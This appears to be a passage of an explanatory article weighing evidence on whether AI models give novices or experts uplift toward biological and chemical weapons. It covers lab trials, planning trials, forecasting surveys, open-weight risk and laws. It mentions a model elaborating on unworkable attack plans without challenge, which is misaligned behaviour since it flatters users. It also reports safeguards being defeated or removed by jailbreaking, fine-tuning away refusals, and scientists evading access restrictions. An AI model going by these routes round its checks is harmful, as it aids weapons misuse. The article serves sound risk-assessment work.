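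Because so few people had finished, the researchers turned to a statistical model that pooled all five tasks and accounted for differences in task difficulty and participant ability. They estimated that people with AI models succeed 1.4 times as often at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI models might therefore reduce success by about a quarter or multiply it by more than 2.5, and the probability that they help at all is about 85%. For the whole core sequence, the estimate was 1.3 (0.69 to 2.35). This analysis deserves less weight than the comparison the researchers had originally planned.

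The upper limit is the sceptics' strongest evidence because it makes a very large effect on laboratory work unlikely, at least for these models and these users. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues reported that models made novices about four times as accurate on tasks done entirely on computers. The lower limit does not prove safety, since an increase of 40% or even 100% would be easily consistent with the data.

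The model group's difficulties only partly fit the tacit-knowledge argument. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, as one would expect if people learn manual skills by watching. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to think the models were helping less, while people without them grew more convinced that models would have helped. But more than half of the internet-only group managed cell culture, which experts had expected to be hard without a mentor. Far more people failed at cloning, where the models often got DNA sequences and materials wrong. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but those requests were no more likely to be right. Better models could fix errors like these even if users' manual skills did not improve.

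The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project. It was harder in others, because they had only eight weeks, could work only during sessions and couldn't ask anyone for help.

### The Los Alamos pilot

Los Alamos National Laboratory was developing a laboratory test with OpenAI when o1-preview came out, and it published a small pilot with o1 in December 2025. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a particular protein, a routine three-day job. Five had o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet.

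Three people with o1 and one without it finished on the first attempt. After a second attempt, the totals were four with o1 and three without, and a chemical test confirmed the protein for three with o1 and two without. Staff also helped people who got stuck, and the task was too easy to separate the groups well. The researchers say the results are consistent with uplift, but they are also consistent with chance.

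The study's observations are more useful than its counts. In early runs, a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The reasoning model seemed to fix this, but some users said that reading its long answers slowed their work.

### Newer models and more skilled users

The sceptics' best trial is out of date, which is the biggest weakness in their case. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial who now works at the evaluation group METR, counts four new leading models that appeared while it was running. Participants got GPT-5 only at the start of the seventh week and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last few days. Hong and colleagues themselves warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. They note that newer systems specialised in biology make far fewer errors in analysing sequences, a task their participants'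 models did badly.

Users may also get better at working with models. Two in five participants with access to models never uploaded a picture, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong with an experiment. Righetti suspects that the trial may understate how much models can help people who know how to use them. That is reasonable, but the trial offers little direct support for it, because participants who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, were not clearly more likely to succeed at cell culture.

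The trial also left out trained people. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about them than about novices, and gave the example of a disgruntled virologist. The tacit-knowledge argument is least reassuring for such a person, who already has the manual skill and can recognise bad advice. Brent and McKelvey similarly complained in the June 2025 draft of their paper that existing benchmarks overlook how models help people who are already skilled. In OpenAI's GPT-4 trial, the experts gained more than the students. But experts need less help to begin with, so their uplift could be small even where they pose the greatest danger.

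In *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), Turner raises the possibility that a novice might use a model to design an experiment and have trained staff or laboratory robots carry it out. This would largely remove the physical difficulties that stopped Active Site's participants. Researchers have barely begun to test that combination.

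## Where the two sides part

Both sides could accept every trial result so far and still disagree about the danger, because they differ on which users' gains matter most, what to compare a new model with, whether findings about biology carry over to chemistry, and how much more likely an attack becomes when models give people more help.

### Novices or trained people

The argument for worrying about novices is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would kill on a huge scale given the means, and that this is as true of biologists as of anyone else. A country of 300 million people with 200,000 biology PhDs would then have about 300 such people, of whom 0.2 on average would hold a biology PhD. A biologist would have to be about 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice for the two groups to pose equal risk.

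Reasoning models may add more risk through trained people than through novices, whose chance of completing a whole attack may be close to zero. Motive may not be spread evenly between the two groups either. The FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence scientist sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Trained people may also benefit from models sooner, since they know what to ask. A model that can't help a beginner complete a project might already get a trained person past the one step that was holding them up, in which case trials with novices would reveal the risk late.

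*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) suggests that people with basic university training may gain more than novices, and that experts in neighbouring fields can use a model to fill gaps in their knowledge. Specialists would mostly gain speed. State programmes would gain least in relative terms, but they have the staff and laboratories to use even a modest improvement. These expectations are reasonable, but they aren't based on measurements.

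The closest thing to a measurement is a planning trial reported in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026). PhD biologists with no weapons experience had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

The twelve biologists who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures in their protocols, against 6.6 for the ten who used the older Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic says the Mythos Preview protocols were also significantly better than those of six biologists who had only the internet. But nobody produced a complete protocol, and Anthropic had said beforehand that it would consider the result notable only if the average was below 1.8.

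Groups this small give noisy results. Ten people using Opus 4.5, an even older model, averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group, though they had four days instead of three to use their 16 hours. Five runs of Mythos Preview working alone, with extra tools, averaged 4.0. The biologists' training therefore added nothing measurable to what the model could do by itself, which weakens the view that trained people get more out of a model, at least in written work.

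In a second trial, ten PhD biologists used the model to plan a biological catastrophe. Graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed, and noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without challenging it. Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to probe the model. The median specialist thought it saved meaningful time, and none thought it gave the rare insights of a world-leading expert. Several said it helped most with the subjects they knew least about, although one cautioned that people are worse at spotting errors outside their own field.

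People disagree about whether saving an expert's time counts as uplift. Anthropic's higher threshold, for novel weapons, covers a model that can "significantly help" teams with expert backing. Anthropic concedes that many models already meet this threshold if it is read very literally, because they make such teams more productive. It interprets the threshold as requiring much more help, like continuous access to a world-leading expert. Anthropic later placed Claude Mythos 5 below the threshold too, but called this "a much less clear judgment" and said that without safeguards the model could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. Someone who worries mainly about experts could reasonably say that the model already provides the kind of uplift that matters.

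Some evidence also comes from real use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists bypassed the company's regional restrictions and used Claude for research that could also support weapons development. Three cases involved viruses and two toxins.

- In the first, Claude's filters blocked requests for help with a grant application for work that could make a virus more dangerous. Claude later gave editorial help with the project's research papers.
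- In the second, the filters kept a researcher off the stronger models. Anthropic judged that the weaker ones gave limited and mainly clerical help over several weeks.
- In the third, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on how certain viruses evade the immune system, in about an hour.
- In the two toxin cases, the filters let most of the work through, because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons.

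The cases show that trained scientists want these models for sensitive research and will evade restrictions to get them. They don't show that anyone was building a weapon, and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. They also don't measure uplift, because nobody knows how well the same scientists would have done without Claude. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, who said it was impossible to tell how, if at all, the research was related to a state weapons programme. He said that evading the restrictions could be a sign of secrecy or just of scientists wanting the best tools.

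The toxin cases still matter for policy because, if trained people are the greater danger, filters built to stop novices will miss much of it. Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

A laboratory trial with trained people would help settle the question, but nobody has published one. Experts differ so much in skill that two small groups are unlikely to be evenly matched. Researchers could avoid this problem by having each expert do one task with a model and a similar task without it, in random order, and comparing each person's two results.

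### Compared with what

People who favour open-weight models argue that only marginal risk should count against a release. If anyone can already download a comparable model, another one adds little danger, while open release lets outsiders inspect the model and spreads its benefits. The argument became much more important in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's o1. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the next month that R1 had done worse than basically any other model in Anthropic's tests of whether models would give out rare information about biological weapons, though he did not think R1 was dangerous yet.

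The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025. When testers used a common technique for defeating safeguards, an updated R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. The test measured how often the models complied, not how useful their help would be. The result also matters less for an open-weight model than for a closed one, since users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards anyway.

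Before releasing its open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss, in August 2025, OpenAI tested what an attacker might achieve by modifying them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI trained gpt-oss to stop refusing and to do as well as possible on biology tasks with a web browser. The altered model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI rated below "High". It did slightly better than existing open-weight models on some biology tests, but OpenAI judged that it did not substantially advance what was already available. This is a much better test than asking the released model dangerous questions and counting refusals, although it only covers the training methods of the time.

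The American company Reflection AI explicitly applied the marginal-risk standard to Beam, its first open-weight model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with twelve other open-weight models and rates Beam's biological and chemical risk "Limited", meaning it does not materially add to the threat from comparable open models.

One piece of evidence was a small trial in which 20 people with no scientific or technical education had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but the median in both groups was zero. One Kimi user scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's total.

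Reflection AI concludes that neither Beam nor Kimi K3 gives novices material uplift. The trial can't show that, because no group worked without a model. It can only compare the two models, and it does so poorly because one person accounts for most of the difference. Participants also had only five hours, whereas Anthropic allowed up to two days in its Claude Opus 4 trial.

Critics of the marginal-risk standard reply that small increases add up. In Reflection's own results, for example, all thirteen open-weight models beat the expert reference score of 31% on SecureBio's test about human pathogens. Beam came first with 61%, but four others scored at least 60%, so its lead looks trivial. The next developer can then compare its model with Beam. If ten releases in a row each score three points more than the one before, no single increase looks important, but together they add 30 points.

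Critics also point out that nobody can recall an open-weight model. If someone later finds a way to make a model much more dangerous, a company that runs the model itself can add filters or withdraw it, but a developer can't do either for copies already on other people's computers. Safeguards on open models are already uneven. Beam refused about 65% of high-risk biology requests and gpt-oss about 61%, but ten of the thirteen models refused 36% or fewer.

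The open-weight side is right that one company's caution achieves less when others offer similar help. In the first of Anthropic's five cases, requests that Claude would have refused went to more permissive models. But this is as much a reason to restrict the permissive models as to release another one.

A trial could test both claims by giving one group the internet, another an existing open-weight model, and a third the new model with its safeguards removed. Comparing the third group with the second would measure what the release adds. Comparing the third with the first would show how much more open models now help than the internet does, which is the accumulated rise that critics worry about.

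### Whether chemistry is different

Aum Shinrikyo failed with biological weapons, but its 1995 chemical attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people and injured many more. Biological and chemical weapons are difficult for different reasons. A contagious virus can spread from a small release, so most of the difficulty is in making it. A chemical harms only the people it reaches, so an attacker needs enough of it and a way to deliver it, and governments control many of the ingredients.

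The tests reflect the difference in scale. Anthropic asked more than a dozen experts to probe Mythos Preview on biology and only two on chemistry. The biological scenarios involved events far worse than COVID-19, while the chemical ones involved more than 3,000 casualties. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, agreed with Anthropic that the model was probably below the threshold for novel weapons. But it objected that only three experts had assessed chemistry and that Anthropic had disclosed no independent check on its chemical and biological conclusions. Reflection AI relied mainly on multiple-choice questions for chemistry and ran no human trial.

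*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports an Amazon study that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. Amazon recruited 527 non-experts to write attack plans with or without a pre-release model. The non-experts in chemistry and biology had taken at least one relevant college course but had not completed a degree in the field. Some people wrote a plan with the model from the start. Others wrote one using only the internet, and some of these later revised it with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had been written or revised with the model.

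The researchers counted uplift as "material" only if the model improved the same measure both for people starting from scratch and for people revising a plan. Each improvement had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale. Only radiological plans met this threshold. Biology showed the least uplift. In chemistry, the model did not improve the science, but it brought the practical side of revised plans, such as avoiding detection, close to the threshold. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its filters. In a repeat test, uplift no longer met the threshold for any kind of weapon.

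This is one of the largest planning trials so far, and it is evidence against assuming that a model good at biology questions must give uplift in planning a biological attack. But a rule this strict will miss some genuine gains, such as a large improvement that appears only when people start from scratch.

Chemistry and biology also seem to differ in ways that a measure of uplift can hide. Experts who graded plans written with the model put the average chance of mass casualties at 11% in chemistry and 2.6% in biology. Since the model made little confirmed difference, chemical plans were probably more workable than biological ones even without it. Chemical weapons may therefore be the greater worry for a small attack, though an engineered epidemic could kill far more people.

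Gupta and colleagues conclude that developers must test models separately for each kind of weapon. If they are right, OpenAI's use of biological tests as the indicator for both biology and chemistry is hard to defend. The laboratory trials by Active Site and Los Alamos covered only biology, and nobody has published an equivalent for chemistry. A trial with harmless reactions of similar difficulty would show whether beginners get stuck in chemistry the same way they do in biology.

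### How much danger uplift adds

Uplift is only one part of the risk, which also depends on how many people attempt an attack and how much harm a successful one would do. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which looks at individuals and very small groups trying to start an epidemic, argues that putting numbers on assumptions like these helps reveal where experts disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute has done this in two surveys.

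In the first, published in July 2025, the median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year. The figure rose to 1.5% if a model matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most experts expected models to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025.

The second survey, reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, was about the Active Site trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to forecast the trial's result before it was known. The table shows the median forecasts for the share of novices who would finish all three core tasks.

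| | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Experts underestimated how quickly models would master the written test, then overestimated how much models would help in a laboratory. This fits the sceptics' claim that written scores poorly predict practical help.

The virologists were furthest off, though with only 17 of them the gap could be chance. Their error bears on Ho and Berg's argument, which doubted the importance of hands-on skill partly because virologists don't single it out as an obstacle. People who have used a technique for years may have forgotten how hard it was to learn. But the virologists mostly overrated the novices, not the models. Their forecasts imply that models would raise the success rate by about a third, while the superforecasters' forecasts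 imply that models would double it.

The forecasters changed their estimates of the danger much less than these errors might suggest. Their median estimate had been a 0.3% chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the result, and the median fell to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

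The forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of people with models succeeded and 5% of those without, a fivefold uplift. Their median estimate of the risk rose only to 0.7%, a little over double. The rise may be small partly because "human-caused" includes laboratory accidents, which don't depend on whether models help attackers. Forecasters may also think that few people would try, or that the later steps would stop most of those who did.

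These figures are opinions, not measurements of the danger. In the initial survey, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The institute's first survey also suggested that the risk would be 1.5% once a model matched the virologists, but the second panel, asked after this had happened, put it at 0.3%. The panels and the questions differed, so the two answers don't strictly contradict each other, but the gap is a good reason not to rely on what people say they would believe if something happened. The surveys are more useful for showing how opinion changed after one disappointing trial, which made many people slightly less worried but convinced very few that the risk had gone away.

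Those who would put the burden of proof on developers can point out that, if an outbreak would kill a million people, raising its yearly probability from 0.3% to 0.7% adds 4,000 expected deaths a year. They add that a trial takes months to run and publish, by which time newer models are in use, and that clear proof might come only from an attack. Those who would put the burden on people calling for restrictions answer that a company can almost never rule out uplift, so precautions adopted because it hasn't been ruled out may never end. Precautions such as filters on dangerous biology also block some legitimate research.

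### Laws that don't wait for proof

Lawmakers have mostly put the burden on developers, though they don't require proof of safety. Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must always assess four risks for their most advanced models, including CBRN attacks and accidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to plan for catastrophic harms, including help with CBRN weapons.

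California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. These include a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, by giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon. The requirement applies even if no one has shown that a model has given a novice uplift in a laboratory. But the law lets each developer set its own thresholds, and it does not forbid the release of a model that crosses them.

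The law also specifies what to compare a model with. It exempts information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. A developer can therefore cite a textbook in its defence, but not a rival's open-weight model.
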